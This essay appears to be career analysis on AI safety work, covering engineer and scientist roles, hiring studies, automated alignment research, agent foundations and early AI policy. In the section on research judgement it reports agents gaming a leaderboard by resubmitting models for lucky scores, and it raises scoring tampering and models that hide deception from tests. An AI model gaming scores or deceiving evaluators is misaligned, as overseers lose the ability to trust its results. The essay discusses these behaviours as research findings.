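Karnofsky put developing safety standards near the end of his list because hardly any jobs in it existed yet. The work meant figuring out what evidence would show that an AI system had become dangerous and what a company should have to prove before it could continue. He thought the potential impact was huge, but warned that people would get little mentorship and that most readers would find a better fit elsewhere. He thought many jobs might follow if the early work went well, including auditing AI companies. Much of this would now come under technical governance, which 80,000 Hours labelled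 a key bottleneck three years later.

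## Does technical AI safety need more engineers or more scientists?

Whenever 80,000 Hours has ranked its career paths, technical research has come first or second, but that entry covers both the engineers who run experiments and the scientists who design them. People deciding how to train need to know which job has the greater shortage of good candidates, because a strong programmer can prepare for engineering work in a few months, while becoming a scientist often means getting a doctorate.

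### Both jobs in one project

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of an alignment researcher's work. The paper doesn't specify which of its three authors did what, and people in small teams tend to do a bit of everything, but it's fairly easy to see which tasks would go to a scientist and which to an engineer.

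The scientist's work came first. "Can AI do alignment research?" is too vague to test, so the authors narrowed it. They picked ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and asked whether agents could retrain small models to fail less often. They also had to decide what would count as success. For each benchmark, meaning a standard test with a score, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

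share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed 40% of the gap. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the shares closed on its three to five benchmarks, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, while another closes 30% on all three. An ordinary average favours the first method, by 40% to 30%, but the geometric mean gives it zero and the second method 30%. Choosing the geometric mean required a judgment about what a real fix would look like, and it prevents agents from getting a good score by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

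The engineer's work was to build a system where the agents could test their methods. The software ran five agents in parallel, gave each proposed method one chip for about 30 minutes of training, passed the resulting model to a separate evaluator and posted the score on a shared leaderboard. It also had to keep one benchmark completely hidden from the agents. A bug there could have ruined the study by letting the agents train their models on the test. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, far too many to run by hand.

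Somebody then had to interpret the results, and an engineer could have built everything perfectly and still misread them. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which tends to be too high. The paper therefore doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

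### Getting in without a doctorate

Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) for people who wanted engineering jobs in AI safety. She said applicants needed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject, or comparable experience, and enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. They didn't need to have done original research. Some jobs required no machine learning, and for the rest she suggested spending at least 200 hours rebuilding and debugging well-known algorithms.

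Her model was Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a good programmer but knew only basic machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. He and a housemate then spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and rebuilding a handful of the algorithms, each of which took two to ten days. Ziegler got a job on Amodei's team. In its podcast with the two of them, 80,000 Hours compared those six weeks with a doctorate that might have taken him six years. The comparison makes the short route look better than it is, because Ziegler could already program well and had advice from the person running the team. He later said he would have liked a little more time on the mathematics.

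Andy Jones was even more encouraging in *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021). He thought anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library could get an interview straight away. Jones worked at Anthropic, which he said was short of engineers in particular. He traced the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which let safety researchers run experiments on a real system instead of mostly predicting what might go wrong. Those experiments required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers, but Jones worried that good engineers were applying for research jobs, where employers judged them on their weaker skills.

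80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide in February 2022, a month before it moved technical research above policy in its ranking. The note said that the need for engineers seemed even greater, and cited Jones. Jones knew his team's vacancies well, but he was also recruiting for them.

The comments under his post are less encouraging. Redwood Research had about 500 applicants for a machine learning course with 30 places. Anthropic required people to work in person, which ruled out several experienced programmers who wrote in. Employers can be desperate for great engineers and still turn away most of those who apply.

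Coding skill isn't enough either. Jones also wanted a thoughtful answer to a question about AI and the future. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* similarly says that hiring managers won't care how good engineers are if they don't care about any of the issues in AI safety.

The requirements for scientists are harder to specify. One of Jones's readers assumed that research scientists usually need a doctorate, and partly for that reason leaned towards engineering. A doctorate is a good way to practise choosing questions, but the qualification itself may matter little. John Teichman, who interviewed employers for MATS in late 2025, found that employers learned far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors seem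 to praise all their students.

### The 2024 hiring study

MATS made the best-known attempt to find out what kinds of people technical teams wanted. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a username), Carson Jones and colleagues (2024), sorted researchers into three types based on 31 anonymous interviews. The interviews took place in winter and spring 2024 and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. Interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts.

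Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each result and decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating. These types don't correspond exactly to the jobs of research scientist and research engineer. A research scientist could be a Connector or an experienced Iterator, and yams thought research engineering was mostly for Iterators, though it had its own technical demands.

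| Where people work | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted Connectors, though most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's idea and wanted people to pursue it. Funders preferred proposals within a few established directions to many new ones. According to yams, many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

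Iterators were also easier to identify than Connectors. If two candidates got the same score on CodeSignal, an online programming test, yams and colleagues considered the faster one the better Iterator. A few interviewees thought these scores would predict other kinds of reasoning about AI safety, but most thought that reliably identifying a Connector took weeks of conversation with several experts.

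One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for the study because a new line of research doesn't create vacancies until somebody has started a team to pursue it, so the interviews could have missed a severe shortage of new ideas. yams said the study had deliberately said little about founding organisations. The study is good evidence about who could get hired in 2024, but much weaker evidence about who would have done the most good.

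Another commenter worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The commenter thought the study undervalued research engineers, because the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without them. The commenter also said that managers were currently the team's most important hires. yams replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so a training programme should still produce more Iterators than managers. But if one manager lets a team hire five more people, an individual who would be equally good at both jobs should probably manage.

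### Plenty of juniors, too few people to supervise them

Two years later the supply of junior researchers was much larger. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows are expected to graduate in 2026, and that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The 3% figure comes from its author's unpublished research. Redwood's 2021 course had room for about 6% of applicants. Many fellowships nevertheless leave places empty. Some get thousands of applications per round, so staff have very little time for each one, and a rejection from one programme is weaker evidence about a candidate than it seems.

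Teichman's interviews help explain why organisations say they can't hire when so many people are trying to enter the field. For MATS, he spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work, and described the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so even organisations with money turn down people who would need much help. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount.

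Fellowships let employers watch someone work, but several interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Research managers could ease the shortage, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says they are among the hardest senior people to find. At MATS, they guide and coordinate researchers to turn good ideas into finished work. A mediocre researcher can be an excellent research manager. About 18 months after the 2024 study, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the field's low-hanging fruit. 80,000 Hours listed research management in June 2026 without calling it a key bottleneck. Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from MATS, which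 employs research managers itself, so this disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

Teichman also found that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, split technical safety into two tracks. Researchers test new ideas, and other staff put them into production, where a change that makes a model less harmful mustn't make it worse at coding or following instructions. The production work requires senior software engineers, and companies mostly fill these roles from their existing workforce. So engineers can still find openings, but someone with years of experience on large commercial systems is much better placed than a programmer who has just finished a fellowship.

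### When AI does the engineering

The advice of 2018 to 2021 assumed that writing code was slow and that good programmers were scarce. AI has quickly changed that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and they don't translate directly into faster research. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speed-up for engineers.

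In September Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated more closely for 11 weeks, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports two of its findings. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. But Anthropic's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things over different periods, and the first came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust people's sense of how much AI helps them.

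Junior engineers may already be affected. Their share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, according to Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the company's internal study. Anthropic said it couldn't establish that AI was the cause, because the business was also growing and changing its priorities. The technical teams were expanding, so the number of juniors hired will have fallen by less than their share did.

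One possible explanation from Teichman's interviewees is that experienced engineers notice when AI has produced badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. The organisations expected to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who were in little demand in 2024, to become more valuable within two years.

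### Will AI learn research judgement too?

Two experiments from summer 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on how much of a scientist's job AI can do. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the model.

First, Chen and colleagues compared agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of those seven, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

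The paper also compares 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, even though choosing a promising method is a large part of what people mean by research judgement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less well-defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when the kind of data in a table has changed. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing power for experiments, to write their own papers. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

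The agents did all the engineering, with human help on only one technical fault. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' hypotheses were also sensible, and similar to the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents were poor at deciding what the evidence showed. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection.

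Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so these results may not hold for long.

Chen's agents started with a definition of success that people had worked hard to write, whereas Kirgis's agents had to work out for themselves what would answer the question. So, at least in mid-2026, AI was good at searching for a solution once somebody had built a trustworthy test, but bad at deciding what to test or when to start again. This favours scientists over engineers, but only scientists who do more than suggest the next method to try. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic also regards "research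 taste", or knowing which problems are worth solving, as the main remaining gap.

There are good reasons to think the gap will close. Anthropic found that its engineers kept most design and "taste" work but were delegating more of it to AI as models improved. In Kirgis's study, AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that human experts criticised. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. Nobody knows yet whether they can, because both papers in the study were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared to do just as well.

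Safety research also needs human judgement because people have to be able to trust the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to check, because people may not notice their mistakes. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 trajectories. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which did little harm. An agent could do more harm by tampering with the scoring. Even if AI matches the best scientists, somebody will need to know enough to tell when it's wrong.

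Automation could also make it harder to train such people. Iterators have traditionally developed their judgement by running huge numbers of experiments and seeing which worked. If agents run the experiments and employers hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get that practice, and the shortage of senior researchers could worsen.

A programmer entering the field now should probably spend less time implementing algorithms than Ziegler did, and more time designing experiments and finding faults in AI-written work. A student considering a long doctorate would be betting that human judgement will still be scarce when they finish. That bet looks better if the doctorate involves useful safety research, because its value then doesn't depend entirely on the job market in the early 2030s.

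### Taking a safety job at a frontier company

Many of the best-equipped technical jobs are at the companies building the most powerful models. When 80,000 Hours surveyed experts for the August 2024 update of its advice, it found a lot of disagreement about whether to take these jobs, even among people with similar views of the risks.

The argument against taking jobs at these companies is that most of them may speed up AI before adequate safeguards exist. The usual reply is that safety jobs are different. 80,000 Hours thinks safety research, security and some governance roles are much more likely to do good than jobs that clearly speed up AI without reducing major risks. It also thinks a responsible company could help by setting a good example and influencing policy. Someone could accept all this and still doubt a particular company. One reader commented on Jones's recruiting post to ask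 why anyone should believe the work would reduce risk on balance, given the suspicion that OpenAI had increased it.

The reply is strongest for work that wouldn't help make models more capable, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its developer. It's weaker for the production track, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't mislead its users is both safer and a better product, and the money it earns can pay for the next, more powerful model. Kidd discussed this unclear boundary between safety and capabilities work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026).

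Automated safety research makes the distinction between engineers and scientists even less clear. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. If alignment training becomes that quick, models will be safer at any given level of capability, but companies will also have one less reason to wait before building the next model.

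Secrecy also complicates the decision, because an applicant can't easily tell from outside how much a given team contributes to speeding up AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had redacted a lot of METR's report because the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

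The word "safety" in a job title isn't enough to judge the job by. An applicant could ask who uses the team's results, whether the company has ever delayed a release because of them, and whether it moves safety staff onto other projects when it's busy. People who don't like the answers can do technical research at universities and nonprofits instead. They will find it hard to learn the production work there, though, since Teichman's interviewees thought nobody could study it outside the frontier companies.

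## Why has agent-foundations research lost ground in career advice?

Most technical safety researchers study AI through experiments, but people in agent foundations work mainly with definitions and proofs. They hope to understand ideal agents before anyone builds a machine powerful enough for the answers to matter. A mathematician choosing a career in 2015 could reasonably have seen this as the core of AI safety. It is now a small and precarious specialism, although advisers outside the field may never have recommended it very strongly.

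### What successive guides recommended

The strongest recommendation came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2015), Soares told students to learn some set theory, logic, computability and probability, then go deep into one research topic. He described the work as much more like pure mathematics than software engineering. Newcomers usually joined MIRI by attending one of its workshops or by solving an open problem and posting the answer online.

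80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) gave broader advice. Its staff had consulted the head of MIRI, but also leading academics and managers at AI companies. They suggested technical work for people who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics, without singling out agent foundations, and warned that academics didn't yet respect the field much.

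By August 2016, 80,000 Hours was hosting *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a reading list that put machine learning first. It placed formal logic among the "more remotely related" subjects and recommended a doctorate in machine learning, statistics or another discipline close to AI. It still included MIRI's agent-foundations agenda among four lists of problems to work on. *AI safety researcher career review*, published later by 80,000 Hours, called MIRI's perspective and agenda "unconventional" compared with those of other labs. It also suggested a machine learning doctorate, partly because people who left AI safety could use it in policy or industry.

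80,000 Hours still says theoretical alignment research would probably suit people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. But it warns that there are fewer jobs, and it describes MIRI in a single sentence, as one of the first groups to worry about the risks.

MIRI changed its own advice much more. Notes at the top of Soares's guide show that by 2019 MIRI was asking programmers to apply for engineering jobs, which didn't require knowing its research. By June 2022 it was hiring less, had paused its AI risk workshops, and was sending readers to a guide to independent research. The recommendation weakened mostly at MIRI, as 80,000 Hours had been steering people towards machine learning since 2016.

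### An agent inside its own world

Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* organised much of the field around a few problems, including how an agent should model the world and how it should choose. Both problems become strange when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

Soares illustrates this with a short computer program called Universe, which contains a smaller program called Agent. Agent can pick action One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium and high score respectively. It mistakenly believes that Two leads to the high score, so it picks Two and gets the medium one.

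Three is obviously the best action. But defending that answer means saying what would have happened if Agent had picked Three, and Agent is a fixed program that always picks Two. Asking what would happen if it picked Three is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 were even.

You could replace Agent's choice with "Three" and run Universe again. This works here, but it can fail when something else in the world depends on the same reasoning. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each must cooperate or defect. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

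| What you change | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, while the other cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| One copy, while the other defects | 0 | 1 |
| Both copies together | 2 | 1 |

If you change one copy's choice while holding the other's fixed, defecting always looks better by one point, so both copies defect and score 1. But identical programs in identical positions always make the same choice, and if you change both choices together, each copy scores 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The right answer depends on which parts of the world should change along with the agent's choice. Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of this existed, even for an agent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of its universe.

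Another approach is to let the agent choose by proving statements such as "if I pick Three, I will get the low score". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. An agent that proved this one would avoid Three, which would make the statement true. Soares points newcomers to a worked example of this problem, in which the agent makes no logical mistake but still gets a worse result than it could have.

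Prediction has a similar problem. Suppose an agent expects to turn left with probability p, and that expectation changes its actual probability of turning left to f(p). The prediction is accurate only if

p = f(p)

An accurate prediction is a fixed point of the function f, meaning a value that f leaves unchanged. If p is the predicted probability that the agent turns left and f(p) = 1 − p, the only accurate prediction is one half. If the agent always turns left when p is below one half and right otherwise, no prediction can be accurate. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, told people who wanted to enter the field to learn enough mathematics to understand all the fixed-point theorems.

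Soares accepted that engineers often build things before they understand them. He thought this was imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent, and that people would be safer if they had a theory of general intelligence before they tried to build a generally intelligent system. The argument was especially attractive in 2015, when nobody had a general-purpose AI system to test.

### Experiments, and a failure that is easy to misread

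Language models probably sped up a shift from agent foundations to machine learning that had already begun. Leike's syllabus put machine learning first in 2016, and MIRI had its own machine learning agenda by that year. In 2020, GPT-3 gave safety researchers a real system to study, as Andy Jones argued when he was recruiting engineers for Anthropic.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published at the end of that year, Soares said that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That work was mostly secret and involved much more engineering than agent-foundations research, so its failure wasn't a verdict on agent foundations. It aimed to find a practical basis for safe AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Soares didn't know whether the problem was poor execution, the difficulty of the task or a flaw in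 the theory.

Agent-foundations research continued alongside the 2017 programme. MIRI's two favourite public projects of 2020 were both in this tradition. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world. So the 2017 programme's failure is only weak evidence against agent foundations. The failure mattered more for jobs, because MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its whole alignment programme around that time.

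The change that affected agent foundations came later, when MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. The agent-foundations team left at the end of June 2024. In a newsletter that year, MIRI said that Soares and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

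Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years.

Short timelines were a better reason for advisers to rank agent foundations lower. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. If theorists need thirty years and AGI arrives in nine, their work would be finished too late, even if it were all correct.

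MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals in 2020, and in the 2024 update they said that most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A reader who trusts their judgement has a reason to go into policy, but little reason to switch from theory to machine learning experiments on current models. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was still better placed to do research and could use its experience in agent foundations to help develop safety standards.

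MIRI's history also shows the risk of training for one employer. It was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, to building communities around 2006, to agent foundations in 2013 and to engineering in 2017. Agent foundations was its main focus for about four years, less time than many people take to finish a doctorate.

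### Slow feedback and few mentors

A theorist can find out quickly that a proof is wrong but may wait years to learn whether a correct theorem has anything to do with safe AI, whereas an experimenter can often find out within days that an idea doesn't work. When MIRI asked Abram Demski for highlights of his work in 2020, he chose one article because it reflected an important shift in perspective, though he called it, in some sense, "a small technical point". He may well have been right about its importance, but very few people outside the field could have checked.

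This makes newcomers hard to judge, much as MATS's interviewees found with Connectors. The best judges are established theorists, and there are few of them.

*AGI safety career advice* tells people with little research experience to find the best mentor they can, even outside alignment. It advises those who want to start without one to choose research with fast feedback loops. This is sensible advice for a typical beginner, and it leads almost everyone away from agent foundations. The paper also says that the best alignment research involves a lot of hands-on work with neural networks, which a committed theorist would dispute.

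### The case for theory

Defenders of theory worry that experiments on today's models will mislead people about stronger ones. If a training method stops a model from deceiving its users, it might have made the model honest, or it might have worked only because the model was bad at hiding things. A more capable model trained the same way could pass the same tests and still be deceptive. More experiments on weak models may not show which explanation is right, but a good theory might at least help researchers work out what to look for.

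Theorists also have to extrapolate, though, from idealised agents, sometimes with unlimited computing power, to real systems that may work very differently. 80,000 Hours adds that a theoretically safe algorithm has to be good enough for industry to adopt it. Experimenters have the advantage because they are more likely to discover their mistakes in time to change course. This is a reason to have more experimenters than theorists, but it doesn't show that theorists are unnecessary.

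Neglect also favours theory, but only if progress is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent foundations is ten times as neglected as experimental work, but that the same percentage increase in effort brings only a twentieth as much progress. If the two matter equally, a new theorist does half as much good as a new experimenter. Soares and Yudkowsky came to doubt the tractability of agent foundations, the part of this calculation that outsiders find hardest to check.

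The research did have some influence. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time", saying that it had produced good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee was giving a personal view of their own organisation, however, and changing how researchers talk about agents does not by itself make an AI system safer.

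Rare talent is probably the best reason for an individual to choose theory. 80,000 Hours suggests theory to people who could have got into a top-10 doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one as undergraduates. Someone like that might be far better at theory than at running experiments, and personal fit could easily outweigh the general ranking. Few people are this talented, which may be one reason why 80,000 Hours had a single entry for technical research on its public list in June 2026 and none for theory. Agent foundations could therefore become more or less promising without that list changing.

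### Openings for theorists

Few employers hire for agent-foundations research. 80,000 Hours says most junior theoretical jobs are probably in universities. Outside universities, it names the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, as the main employer, along with some teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023 ARC was willing to hire people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the person had thought a lot about alignment.

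Some theory jobs are outside agent foundations. ARC, for example, looks for alignment strategies that companies could adopt today and that would still work on future systems. A mathematician who mainly wants to prove useful things about AI has more options than one who wants to work out what an agent is.

Agent-foundations researchers still had some sources of funding and a few fellowship places after MIRI withdrew. Most MATS mentors focus on experiments, according to 80,000 Hours, but ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had supported mathematical alignment work, reported that MATS scholars were working on infra-Bayesian problems. ALTER was also excited about a new funding stream from ARIA, a British government research agency.

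Independent research is possible but insecure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. This is only one case, and a month isn't long to wait for a grant, but a newcomer without his years of published work would probably find it harder to persuade a funder. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter thought the split might help the team raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. Another commenter was helping the team's members look for a legal and financial home, but said they hadn't yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda.

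A neglected field will always have few jobs, so these facts don't refute the argument from neglect, but they do lower a typical applicant's chance of being paid to do the work. Someone with savings, a university post or an unusually good research record can take that risk more easily than someone who needs a salary next year.

AI systems that prove theorems could strengthen the case for agent-foundations research. The second commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, because theorists might make rapid progress once AI could help them. If AI can do a decade of mathematics in a year, short timelines are a weaker objection to the research. Proofs are well suited to automation because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

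A computer can't check whether a theorem was worth proving the way it can check a proof. In the two-copies game, the arithmetic is trivial, and the hard part is deciding what should change along with an agent's choice. MIRI noted in 2020 that researchers often get stuck because they are looking at a problem in the wrong way or lack a simple formal model for testing their intuitions. An AI system could produce thousands of correct theorems from a bad definition of an agent, and somebody would still have to notice the problem. Theorem provers therefore improve career prospects more for people who are good at choosing definitions than for people who are mainly good at finding proofs.

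A mathematician can test her fit for agent-foundations research before giving up other options. 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and a similar time trying to develop new ideas about it. If that goes well, a doctorate in probability theory or theoretical computer science would let her continue with a supervisor and a salary, and give her skills that other employers want. She could also lead experimental research first and move into theory later.

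## How did AI policy become a leading recommendation between 2017 and 2022?

In 2017, hardly anyone would pay a newcomer to work on AI policy with catastrophic risks in mind. 80,000 Hours still put this work first on its September 2018 list. Most of the jobs appeared later, and many depended on one donor.

### Two guides from Oxford

Two people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote career guides to AI policy in 2017. 80,000 Hours published the first guide, Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, in June. Brundage separated short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term ones, such as how to avoid an arms race over highly capable AI. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable systems.

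Anyone who wanted to do long-term research had few places to apply. Brundage wrote that "there are not as many places where serious work is ongoing" and gave a list he called nearly comprehensive. 80,000 Hours has since edited the guide, but even the later version has only eight entries, including the AI developers DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. The same month, Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The title refers to how much work needed doing, although there were very few vacancies.

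Carrick Flynn tried to explain that mismatch in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He thought the basic questions were so tangled that most researchers couldn't get started on them. Someone had to define the questions before anyone could answer them, and without answers nobody knew which laws to push for. He therefore expected a large majority of interested people, including extremely talented ones, to struggle to contribute directly for some time.

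Flynn called the missing work "disentanglement research", a term he coined for the post. As an example, his colleague Ben Garfinkel suggested mapping the plausible ways AI could develop and how the right policies would differ between them. If AI improved steadily, as industrial technology did, governments could respond to problems as they appeared. If it jumped suddenly from roughly present-day systems to ones that beat people at nearly everything, governments might need to have everything ready beforehand.

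On this view, one more good disentangler would be enormously valuable. If one person's work lets fifty others start a year sooner, it adds fifty years of useful work. But Flynn couldn't say what made people good at disentangling. He had tried it and failed, and the only reliable sign of talent he knew of was having done it well before. One reader searched the FHI and MIRI websites for the term, found nothing, and asked for three examples. Another said the post had both made him aware of the problem and put him off helping, and suggested a short essay test to find people with the skill.

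These complaints point to a real weakness in the post as career advice. Flynn may have been right about the bottleneck, but hardly any of his readers could have known whether they were suited to relieving it. His other requests were more practical. FHI needed to fill four operations jobs within a few months, and the field was short of people who knew Chinese politics, international relations or law.

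### Finding good policies and carrying them out

Both guides separated research to find good policies from the work of putting them into practice. One of Flynn's open questions was whether AI developers should face strict liability, which would make them pay for accidents even if they had been careful. A researcher would study how such a rule would affect safety and competition. A congressional aide would draft the clause, look for sponsors and negotiate with other offices. Jade Leung, who commented on Flynn's draft, pointed out a job in between, working out which legal mechanism would best achieve a chosen strategy.

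Brundage thought that practitioners needed stronger social skills than researchers, but that research was more valuable at the time. Advocates had few good proposals to promote, and he expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years. He and Flynn both told newcomers to learn and to get into influential positions first, and Flynn particularly recommended the US federal government.

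Brundage and Flynn were afraid of doing harm. Brundage warned that telling governments AI would give them an edge over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Poor or sensational analysis could also discredit the whole field. Flynn added that it's hard to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for. He thought there were only three or four safe recommendations: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects between governments. He had even heard plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be harmful in the case of AI.

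There is a particular danger when many people can act alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposal would do harm and that each of ten people has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it would help. If they judge independently and any of them can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. This problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, supports Brundage's advice to discuss plans in detail with experts before acting. But a group that waits for a majority will also block some good proposals, and the delay has drawbacks too.

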